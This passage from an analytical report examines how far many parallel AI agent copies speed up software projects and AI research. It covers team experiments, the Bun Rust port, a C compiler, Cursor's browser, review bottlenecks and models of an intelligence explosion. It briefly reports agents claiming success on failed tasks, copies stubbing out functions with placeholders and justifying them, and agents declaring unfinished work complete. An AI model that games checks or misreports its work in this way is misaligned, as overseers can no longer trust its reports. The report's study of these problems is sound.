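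Yu and colleagues' five workers, by contrast, used only 16% more tokens than one worker. The workers never talk to each other, and the planner reads a short written report from each instead of everything that appeared on the screen. This saves tokens but loses information. On a standard set of desktop tasks, the planner with a single worker completed fewer than an agent without a planner in the web browser Chrome (46% against 63%) and the image editor GIMP (65% against 81%). In those programs, the next step often depends on what the screen looked like before, which a written report doesn't convey well.

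Kim and colleagues counted turns, in which an agent reasons and responds. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. They estimate that turns grow as roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, which would mean about 157 turns for ten agents. The estimate uses averages for teams of no more than four agents, and much of the estimated growth comes from differences between team designs, so it is a weak basis for predictions about large teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

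*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026) appears to offer a more precise answer. In the study, teams of 1 to 32 agents using the model Kimi K2 built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. "Token efficiency" was best at about eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the other.

Wu and colleagues divide the tokens a whole team uses to build an online shop by the number of agents, and this figure is lowest near eight agents. Total token use can still rise as use per agent falls. For example, if one agent uses 100,000 tokens and a team of eight uses 400,000 for the same application, use per agent halves while the total quadruples. In the experiment, the total kept rising as agents joined, so a single agent always used the fewest tokens. The minimum near eight probably marks the point where sharing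 fixed work, such as writing the specification, no longer offsets the growing token use for coordination. This part of the study measured neither quality nor time, so it can't show whether the extra tokens improved either.

Wu and colleagues also tested a version of Brooks's surgical team in which specialised agents communicate mainly through a coordinator. On five applications, it completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for the coding agent Claude Code, and used about as many tokens. It took 34% longer on average, though one application accounts for most of the difference. It completed far more of the work than MetaGPT, an older system of agents with fixed roles (84% against 51%), but used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. On jobs this small, a well-organised team did about as well as a single capable agent and saved no time.

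### What a test on month-long projects would need

None of these experiments comes close to six months of work. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, building a whole web application took a few minutes, and STORM's 13 hours covered 16 separate libraries. The teams were also small. Wu and colleagues used up to 32 agents and the other experiments used no more than nine, so the results don't show how a hundred or a thousand would behave. Most of the models are at least a generation older than GPT-6 Astra.

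The short tasks could make teams look either worse or better than they would be on long projects. Reading the instructions and agreeing on a plan take up a large part of a five-minute job but might take up very little of a six-month one, which would favour teams on long projects. But a five-minute job leaves little time for a wrong decision to spread before anyone notices it. Of the 125 tasks that Yu and colleagues' system failed, it reported success on 111, and in a long project other copies would have built on that work.

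Real projects also rarely offer the advantage of knowing the dependencies in advance. Mieczkowski and colleagues wrote the dependencies into their jobs, and the tests in Commit0-Lite show the manager much of how the missing code has to fit together. Planners still made mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' shopping tasks, the planner sometimes told each worker to save the cheapest offer from one shop, and no agent compared offers across shops. Such errors in dividing the work or combining the results caused 30% of the failures that the system had reported as successes.

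Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they will also work better alone. Progress could therefore make teams both more effective and less necessary, and the older results can't show which effect will be larger.

To settle how well many copies replace one long-running agent, a test would need projects that take skilled people months and have checkable goals. Finished projects would be convenient because their records show how long people took and in what order they worked, but the models must not have seen them in training. A company's unpublished software would be one example. The teams should receive only the goal, so that they have to find the dependencies themselves.

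The same model would then have to attempt each project in several ways:

- as a single agent that runs for as long as it can
- as a relay, with one copy working at a time
- in teams of about ten, a hundred and a thousand copies

Each arrangement would need two trials, one with the total number of tokens equal across arrangements and one with the number per copy equal. The first would show whether a team makes better use of the same tokens, as in Kim and colleagues' study, and the second how much sooner it finishes when computing power is plentiful. The relay would separate the benefit of having fresh copies from the benefit of having them work at once. If the relay and the small team both finish, their times would also give a rough estimate of the project's parallelism.

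The researchers would also have to record which results each copy waited for and which work the team threw away. Otherwise, they might attribute a team's slowness to a long critical path when the real cause was a bad plan or a shortage of computing power. People who had not followed the project should examine the final result, since the agents' reports are unreliable.

Running each trial five times on ten month-long projects would take 500 attempts, which is probably too expensive for most research groups. A smaller version could leave out the largest teams and use projects of one or two weeks, which are long enough for hidden mistakes and forgotten decisions to matter.

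## Large software projects built by many agents at once

Outside controlled experiments, companies have run teams of between 16 and several hundred copies on real software for a week or more. The leaders of three such projects have described them in detail. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explains how he moved a widely used program from one programming language to another. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports a February 2026 test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an attempt to build a web browser at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools.

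| | Bun port | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies at once | about 64 at peak | 16 | several hundred at peak |
| Duration | 11 days | two weeks | about a week |
| Size | 535,496 lines translated | about 100,000 new lines | over 1 million new lines |
| Cost | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 | not published |
| Who divided the work | one engineer, using existing files, error lists and tests | the copies, using failing tests | planner agents |
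| Result | in everyday use | compiles many programs, with gaps | a research project, not meant for outside use |

All three accounts come from employees of companies that sell AI models or coding tools. These companies have little reason to publish failures, so the projects show what many agents can build together but not how often they succeed.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes. Sumner estimated that translating Bun into Rust would take three engineers who knew the code about a year. In May 2026 he did it alone in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which had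 bought Bun five months earlier. The translation cost $165,000, or about $4,600 for each person-month in his estimate.

The parallel work began only after some serial preparation. Sumner and Claude spent three hours discussing how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers for the other agents. A trial on three of the 1,448 files followed. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two more looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them.

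Two minutes into the full run, copies that shared a folder began to undo each other's work with commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes. Separate folders for all of them would have filled the disk. Sumner banned the commands and used four folders, each with 16 copies. He also banned slow commands such as compiling, so no one knew whether any of the new code worked until all of it existed. The copies had translated everything after about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

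Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 parts that compile separately. Such parts can't have circular dependencies, so agents first had to decide where to move the code that caused them. The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, which 64 copies could divide among themselves.

Later stages of the project had less work to divide among the copies. In Sumner's record, 3,806 of the project's 6,502 commits (59%) were made on 6 May, when the copies were working through compiler errors, and 55 were made on 10 May. By about then, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23 in two days, too few for each of the 64 copies to work on a different one. Commits are a crude measure, because they vary in size and copies also wait for tests to run. But testing and cleanup took up roughly the last six of the 11 days, close to the half of a schedule that Brooks recommended for testing.

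Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, some copies replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments justifying them. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

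The result is the easiest of the three to check. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found its version number in his installation. Sumner reports that the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

### A C compiler and one shared bug

A compiler turns a program's source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini asked 16 copies to write a C compiler from scratch that could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. No coordinator assigned the work. A copy claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder, and if two copies tried to claim the same task, the version-control software rejected the later claim. The copy then did the work on its own set of files and merged the result. A new copy took its place with an empty context and had to learn the state of the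 project from progress notes, so work was handed from one copy to the next as well as divided among them. If all 16 places stayed busy for two weeks, the project's nearly 2,000 sessions averaged about 2.7 hours each.

While hundreds of tests were failing, each copy could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each copy tried to compile a different small open-source program. Compiling the kernel could not be divided this way. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 copies achieved no more than one.

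Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to make the work divisible again. A new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, Claude's compiler had introduced no bug that mattered in the selected files. If it failed, the copy running the test moved some of the selected files over to GCC and tried again, until it found the file at fault. Each copy had a different selection, so each found different bugs. Later the copies also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

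The bugs in the kernel were mostly independent of each other, but the agents could only find them one at a time because the first failure hid all the others. A project can therefore look sequential when it only lacks a way to test its parts separately, and a better test can shorten the span without changing the product.

There were some problems that no copy could solve. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up on x86 processors, and it must fit into 32 kilobytes. The team's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the finished compiler calls GCC for that piece. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to remove several remaining limitations but did not fully succeed. He thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler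 could not compile any large real program.

### A browser without a settled design

Cursor first tried a single copy of Opus 4.5 on its project, but it lost track of the plan and announced success far too early. Cursor then tried a team of equals, who claimed tasks in a shared file that only one agent at a time could change. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the file. Cursor removed the wait by letting them all write to the file at once, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes.

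Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In one, a lead agent handed out tasks from a fixed plan, and the slowest worker held everyone up. In another, a single agent planned, supervised, reviewed and merged, and it began to stop at random and claim that unfinished work was complete. In the final design, a planner divides the goal among sub-planners, who can divide their parts again. Each worker completes one task on its own set of files and sends a written report to the planner or sub-planner that requested the task.

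Two forms of quality control were also serial steps. At first, all finished work had to pass through one "integrator" agent. Hundreds of workers queued for it, so Cursor removed it and let workers resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor also tried requiring every commit to be error-free. One small mistake in shared code could then stop the whole team, while many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. When Cursor accepted a low, steady error rate and left the remaining errors for a final clean-up, the team reached about 1,000 commits an hour.

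Sumner's ban on compiling had a similar effect. Both projects gained speed by postponing checks, which works as long as the errors stay easy to fix. But near the end, Carlini had to add stricter tests because the copies kept breaking features that had worked.

A final clean-up can't easily repair a wrong design. The first version of the browser settled into an architecture that Cursor could not extend into a full browser, and Lin blames the original human-written instructions. A later run reorganised the program into many self-contained parts. This badly broke the code, but the agents had it working again within a few days and wasted much less time waiting for it to compile.

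Neither of Cursor's reports gives the cost or describes how well the browser handles ordinary websites. *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents*, a post by the critic embedding-shape, argues that the company implied success without enough evidence. A million lines of code written in a week shows that hundreds of agents can keep writing at once, but is little evidence of how much progress they made.

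### What made the work divisible

Bun's existing code made it possible to divide the work and judge the results. Each Zig file became a task, and the old program's behaviour showed what the new one should do in almost every case. The tests, which make more than a million individual checks, are written in TypeScript, so they run on either version. The C compiler project used test suites and GCC for the same purposes.

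These aids took far longer to create than the projects that used them. Sumner began Bun in 2021, and its tests accumulated over the next five years. The 11 days therefore show how long it took to rebuild a known program, but not how fast 64 copies could have invented it. Even a million checks missed some faults. In one place, the translated code put a necessary action inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the fault never appeared in the debug versions that developers use.

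In a new system, a copy often can't tell whether its piece is right, because that depends on decisions others haven't made yet. Planner agents can still create tasks for everyone, but if the design changes, the team has to discard or rework the results. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed Carlini's project and concluded that AI is automating implementation and translation, which makes design more important (summarised in Willison 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*).

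### How much the number of copies contributed

None of the three projects gave a single agent the same job and enough time to finish it. Cursor first tried using one agent, but that attempt isn't a fair comparison because Cursor later changed both the model and the instructions. The accounts therefore don't show how much each of three possible reasons contributed to the speed: many copies worked at once, each copy works faster than a person, and fresh copies replaced those that had filled their context.

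The token counts allow a rough estimate of the first. Bun's copies wrote 690 million tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a plausible but assumed rate, one copy would need 160 days to write that many, about 15 times as long as the project took. The compiler's 140 million tokens would take one copy 32 days, only 2.3 times the two weeks that project took. Both estimates leave out the time a single copy would spend waiting for tests, which would make the true gain from parallel work larger. But a single copy might also need fewer tokens, since it would not repeat other copies' work or have to familiarize itself with the project 2,000 times. The gain was probably real in both cases, but well below 64-fold for Bun and 16-fold for the compiler.

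### From written code to released software

At most companies, a programmer submits an agent's code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company placed no limits on the use of AI tools.

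By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI probably caused only part of the increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7.

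Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of pull requests with written human comments grew by a factor of about 1.7. If the company had required such comments on the same share of pull requests as before, and reviewers had put in no more effort than they did, the total number of pull requests could also have grown by a factor of only about 1.7.

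The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and neither did quick follow-up fixes. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

The gap is larger between writing code and releasing it. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and whole releases 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that about 64% of the work behind a release had not become faster with AI. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the largest increase in the study and releases can differ in size.

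### The human reviewer as a serial step

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model of why people hold up AI agents. A task consists of E decisions. In a share ν of them, the agent cannot predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. People also spend time checking the results, correcting errors and dividing up the work, and the model assumes that each of these costs a fixed amount per decision. Total human effort is then

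H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. Better agents can reduce every number in the brackets, but twice the task still needs twice the human effort. Effort stops growing with the size of the task only if all four numbers are zero.

Suppose one person has to spend six minutes on instructions and checks for every hour of work by the copies. A project of 1,040 hours then takes at least 104 hours, however many copies there are. The person's time acts like the serial fraction in Amdahl's law and limits the speed-up to a factor of ten.

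Adding reviewers can relax this limit, but not a true dependency. Ten people could do the 104 hours of checking in a little over ten hours if the parts are separate, although they would have to coordinate. In the team version of Liang's model, a job that 100 people without AI finish in 100 units of time takes 55 units with agents that multiply each person's output by ten, and the best team has only 18 people. The extra output makes it harder to fit everyone's work together. Liang chose the figures for coordination overhead for illustration and did not measure them.

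Liang acknowledges that the straight-line relationship follows directly from the model's assumptions. The paper's simulations use the same assumptions, so they don't test them. The Bun port casts doubt on the assumption that decisions are independent. Sumner's three-hour discussion produced rules that applied to all 1,448 files, and a program twice as long in the same style would probably not have needed a discussion twice as long. Liang accepts that one instruction can settle many later decisions, but still expects total effort to grow almost in proportion. Liang also identifies agents that learn during a task as the most likely reason the model would fail.

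### When nobody reviews the work

Many projects already do without human review. Several of the practitioners' posts collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) call review the new bottleneck, and skipping it is one way to avoid the delay. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI research and development code, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of pull requests from contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

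AI copies pursuing their own goal would not need a person to choose it for them. Liang places this case outside the model. Such copies would also have no reason to wait for a human reviewer. The gap between how much code ordinary companies write and how much software they release is therefore a poor guide to how fast the copies could work.

The copies would still need to check their work. Other copies can do much of this in parallel, as in the Bun port, where two reviewers examined every change, seeing only the change and not the author's reasoning. Sumner gives examples of serious memory errors they caught in code that compiled cleanly. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and it took a person to notice that some of them were filling the program with placeholders.

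How much this matters depends on whether the project already has a way to test the result. An AI system moving to different hardware, for example, might have to translate the software that runs it. It could compare the new version's outputs with the old one's, much as Sumner did, and might lose little by having no human reviewer. A system designing something new would have no such reference. It would have to notice for itself, as Cursor's staff did with the first browser, that hundreds of copies were building on the wrong design.

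## Economists' and forecasters' estimates of what extra researchers add

The experiments with agent teams used at most 32 copies, so they provide little evidence about teams of thousands. Economists have long studied how much faster a field of research advances when more people work in it, and AI forecasters have borrowed their main formula to estimate what would happen if copies of a model took over AI research. One number in that formula, the parallelization penalty λ (lambda), represents everything that makes a thousand researchers contribute less than a thousand times as much as one.

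### The exponent λ

The formula comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI and write it as

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, it is the efficiency of the algorithms, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and L is the number of researchers. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder ideas become to find as the field advances. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

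If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would make a field advance twice as fast. At 0.6, the field would advance 1.5 times as fast, and at 0.4, only 1.3 times. Duplicated effort is one reason for the shortfall. The economist Phil Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a factory with twice the workers and materials can always make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But if two teams write the same paper, the second paper is worth almost nothing.

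The formula describes a field, which can always start more projects, so it has no equivalent of the span. Under it, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. For a group of copies with one fixed goal, such as building a particular piece of software, the span is a better guide than λ.

The formula also uses only the number of people, not how fast they work. Faster work shortens every step, so the project speeds up in proportion until researchers have to wait for something that has not sped up, such as an experiment. The table shows how much faster a group would have to work to match the gain from adding people.

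| λ | 10 times as many researchers | 50 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times the speed | 2.2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 10 | 63 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |

### Why forecasters disagree about its value

Some forecasters treat 0.4 as a middle estimate of λ, while others treat it as about the harshest penalty worth considering. In an online discussion, one participant gave 0.4 as a median but acknowledged that very little evidence constrains it. Someone replied that a thousand average researchers at OpenAI would then achieve no more than one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed, which seemed implausible. But 0.4 also implies that a thousand researchers are equivalent to a hundred working at 2.5 times normal speed, which seemed reasonable. One participant settled on about 0.55 for realistic changes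 in the number of researchers.

Both reactions make sense if λ changes with the size of the group, as it does in the software project with ten modules. Going from five copies to ten cuts that project's duration from 240 hours to 180, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.415. If this exponent always held, a single copy would need 468 hours and a thousand copies would need 27. In fact, a single copy needs 720 hours, and a thousand copies still need 180, the project's span. An exponent measured in the middle of the range therefore underestimates how much the first few workers shorten the project and overestimates how much the last few hundred do.

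A research field probably differs from a single project only in degree. The first ten researchers in a field can each take a separate, promising question, but the ten-thousandth may have to choose between a poor question and one someone is already working on. A value of λ that fits a doubling of staff at a large company is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase.

The participants were also unsure whether they meant the same thing by λ. It can cover only duplicated effort, or also the effect of more researchers sharing the same computing power for experiments. If sharing computing power halves the exponent, a λ of 0.4 for both effects together means 0.8 for duplication alone, and at 0.8 a thousand researchers would equal one working at 250 times normal speed.

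### A week, a year and fifty years

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland consider what a company would lose with a small, slow workforce, since the gains from a huge, fast one are hard to test. They imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
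|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | one week | one year | fifty years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | like a future leading AI company | all world-class |

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 copies of a model, each as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast, so its fifty years of work would take one calendar year. Its advantage over NormalCorp is similar to NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, with a larger increase in staff, so it should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

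The comparison changes both the number of researchers and their speed, which contribute very different amounts. Having fifty times as many researchers multiplies output by about five at λ = 0.4 and nine at λ = 0.55. Greenblatt and Lifland are more pessimistic about large numbers of researchers. They use an exponent of 0.7 for the step from 800 people to 4,000 and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. Each step roughly triples output, although the first multiplies the staff by five and the second by fifty.

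Working 50 times as fast, by contrast, multiplies progress by 50 until the company has to wait for experiments. Together with the tripling from numbers, this would make AutomatedCorp's workforce about 160 times as effective as NormalCorp's, even before counting its better staff. In guessing 20, Greenblatt therefore already assumes that the fixed supply of computing power removes most of the gain. On these numbers, 200,000 copies working at human speed would add little, making progress at most about three times as fast as 4,000 equally good people.

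#### Objections and replies

One objection is that a week is unnaturally short for research. People lose much of it to getting started and switching between tasks, so SlowCorp may do badly for reasons that give AutomatedCorp no advantage. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that the step from a week to a year probably matters more than the step from a year to fifty years. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks, and note that fifty uninterrupted years would have some similar advantages.

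The changes in quality are also asymmetrical. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, who may be responsible for much of a company's progress. AutomatedCorp gains many more people at a level that a few of NormalCorp's staff have already reached.

A more serious objection is that a company needs both researchers and computing power, as a wheat farm needs both land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual amount would hardly help. If today's companies have roughly the right balance, losing researchers would hurt them more than adding researchers would help. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without becoming useless, so the two inputs do not have to be balanced within a narrow range.

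That reply depends on what researchers need computing power for. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, notes that the most important experiments may be those that use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Leading models have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't run more of these experiments than before. If so, the past ten-million-fold increase is no test of what happens when researchers multiply but the number of such experiments stays the same.

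Companies also adapt to the number of researchers and chips they have. Critics of the thought experiment pointed out that an industry that had always worked with few researchers and plenty of chips would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. SlowCorp would do much better in that industry than in ours, but nobody can say by how much.

Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who have the same chips as people but think fifty times more slowly. To them, an ordinary human company would look like AutomatedCorp. Human researchers have no reason to think that the gains from faster thinking stop at exactly their own speed, so they should expect a further increase to help about as much as the last one. This argument works fairly well for speed but less well for the number of researchers, because duplicated effort is a specific reason for gains to shrink as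 a group grows. Greenblatt and Lifland lower the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 for this reason.

### λ in models of a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without extra hardware. The research group Forethought has published two models of it. In one, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson examine whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI did all the research.

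Jones's formula gives a simple test. If better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more copies, the number of researchers L grows in line with A. Putting A in place of L gives a growth rate of

Ȧ / A = A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the workforce.

During steady growth, r also equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort, so Eth and Davidson can estimate it from past growth. They conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r in three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 with substantial uncertainty. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would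 rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

Historical data show the ratio of λ to β, r, but not λ itself. A field with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 would have the same record of steady growth as one with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, because r is 1.2 in both. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, the first field would advance 16 times as fast and the second four times as fast. This is the main reason that decades of data on research fields are of so little use for estimating the value of a thousand extra copies.

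#### Adding limited computing power

Davidson and Houlden's model includes computing power for experiments, which it holds constant. Research effort R combines the researchers' work L with the computing power C:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

Forethought sets α at 0.5, which gives researchers' work and computing power equal weight. The pace of progress depends on R^λ, where R combines these two inputs, and Forethought's middle estimate of λ is 0.6. Doubling the number of researchers alone therefore multiplies the pace by 2^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 1.23. Forethought calls the combined exponent p and tests values from 0.15 to 0.6, with a middle value of 0.3.

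The model starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. The 30-fold increase in numbers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and the 30-fold increase in speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together they make it about 15 times as fast. If λ were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the increase in numbers would make progress 2.0 times as fast, and the gain from speed would stay the same.

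Other methods give different answers. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey of five researchers about such a workforce. The researchers' answers implied a tenfold speed-up in software progress when they estimated the total directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they estimated each source of the gain separately. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

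After this initial jump, r determines whether progress accelerates, and p determines how quickly the pace changes. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect of p if r stays at 1.2, Forethought's middle estimate.

| p | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a doubling after ten doublings, compared with the first |
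|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 50% |

In the full model, r falls as software approaches its limits, so the acceleration eventually stops. Forethought estimates a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress at the recent rate would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

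Their estimate of r involves a lot of judgement. They start from data on image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raise the figure to about 4 because better training also makes models more capable and because developers improve models after training. They then lower it to 1.2, partly because the supply of chips is fixed and returns may worsen over time. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both strong acceleration and a rapid slowdown.

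The model assumes λ is constant, and this assumption matters more than the exact value of λ. With computing power included, r equals λα/β, which is 0.6 × 0.5/0.25 = 1.2 at the middle estimates. Suppose λ is 0.6 for teams of the sizes seen so far but drops to 0.4 when millions of copies work at once. Ideas would be as hard to find as before, so β would stay at 0.25 and r would fall to 0.8. Progress would then slow down instead of accelerating, even if every historical estimate was correct. Chan and colleagues expect full automation to expand the workforce a hundredfold within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains, which would soon take the model far outside the range of its data.

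### A ceiling on how many researchers a field can use

Trammell makes a stronger version of this criticism. He argues that a field can use only so many researchers at any moment, and that adding more than that achieves nothing. In terms of Jones's formula, λ drops to zero.

His example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Carlini's test for the C compiler similarly let 16 copies look for different bugs in the Linux kernel instead of all fixing the same one.

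AI research has two limits of this kind. Experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and put those results together. The amount of useful research therefore depends on the number of researchers available or the number who can do useful work with existing tools, whichever is smaller.

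Suppose a company has 1,000 copies doing research and its tools can keep 10,000 busy. If the number of copies grows tenfold each year and the number the tools can keep busy only doubles, the copies reach that ceiling after about 17 months. From then on, the useful workforce grows only as fast as the ceiling, doubling each year no matter how many copies the company can run.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result once AI does all the research |
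|---|---|
| at least as fast as the supply of researchers | the usual models hold |
| faster than technology in general, but slower than the supply of researchers | progress still explodes, but later |
| only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth | growth may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he argues that past growth rates are not enough to predict one, especially not its timing. He believes most fields have had too few researchers to reach their ceilings. If he is right, historical data contain almost no information about where those ceilings are.

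The same lack of data makes his own model hard to apply. He gives no estimate of the ceiling for AI research, and it could be far above the number of copies companies will soon be able to run. He thinks the ceiling could rise sharply when copies replace people, because copies may be much easier to coordinate. Automation could also speed up research without adding copies, for example by giving each copy better judgement about which experiments to run.

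The similarity of the copies, however, reduces what extra ones add. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. He expects developers to make copies more varied over time, but considers their present similarity a severe limitation. This agrees with the experiments in which 30 copies of a model were worth fewer than two independent ones. It suggests that the ceiling on gains from adding copies may be low for work that depends on new ideas and much higher for work that copies can divide and test.

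#### Measuring the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train efficiently. If progress rises by the same proportion each time the group doubles, a single value of λ describes it. If progress levels off at some size, the group has reached its ceiling. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the ceiling can rise.

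Each group would need the same starting point and the same amount of time. Otherwise the researchers could mistake the problem's growing difficulty for a penalty on parallel work. METR's trial of its expenditure horizon used the same contest but had no teams, so it can't show where extra agents stop helping.

Trammell's paper on the model, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, adds a test based on the history of the contest. Different people could have found past improvements at the same time if those improvements work independently, but people could probably have found an improvement that helps only when earlier ones are in place only after those earlier ones. The record of improvements would show something like the span of a research field without anyone running a thousand agents.

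Both tests would probably overestimate the ceiling for leading models. Experiments on a small model run quickly and use little compute, so agents wait less for results and can try more ideas at once.

### How strong the feedback is today

The models of an intelligence explosion describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's AI systems already speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is greater than 1:

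- the return to research, which is the same ratio as r
- the increase in research effort from a more capable model
- the increase in capability from better algorithms

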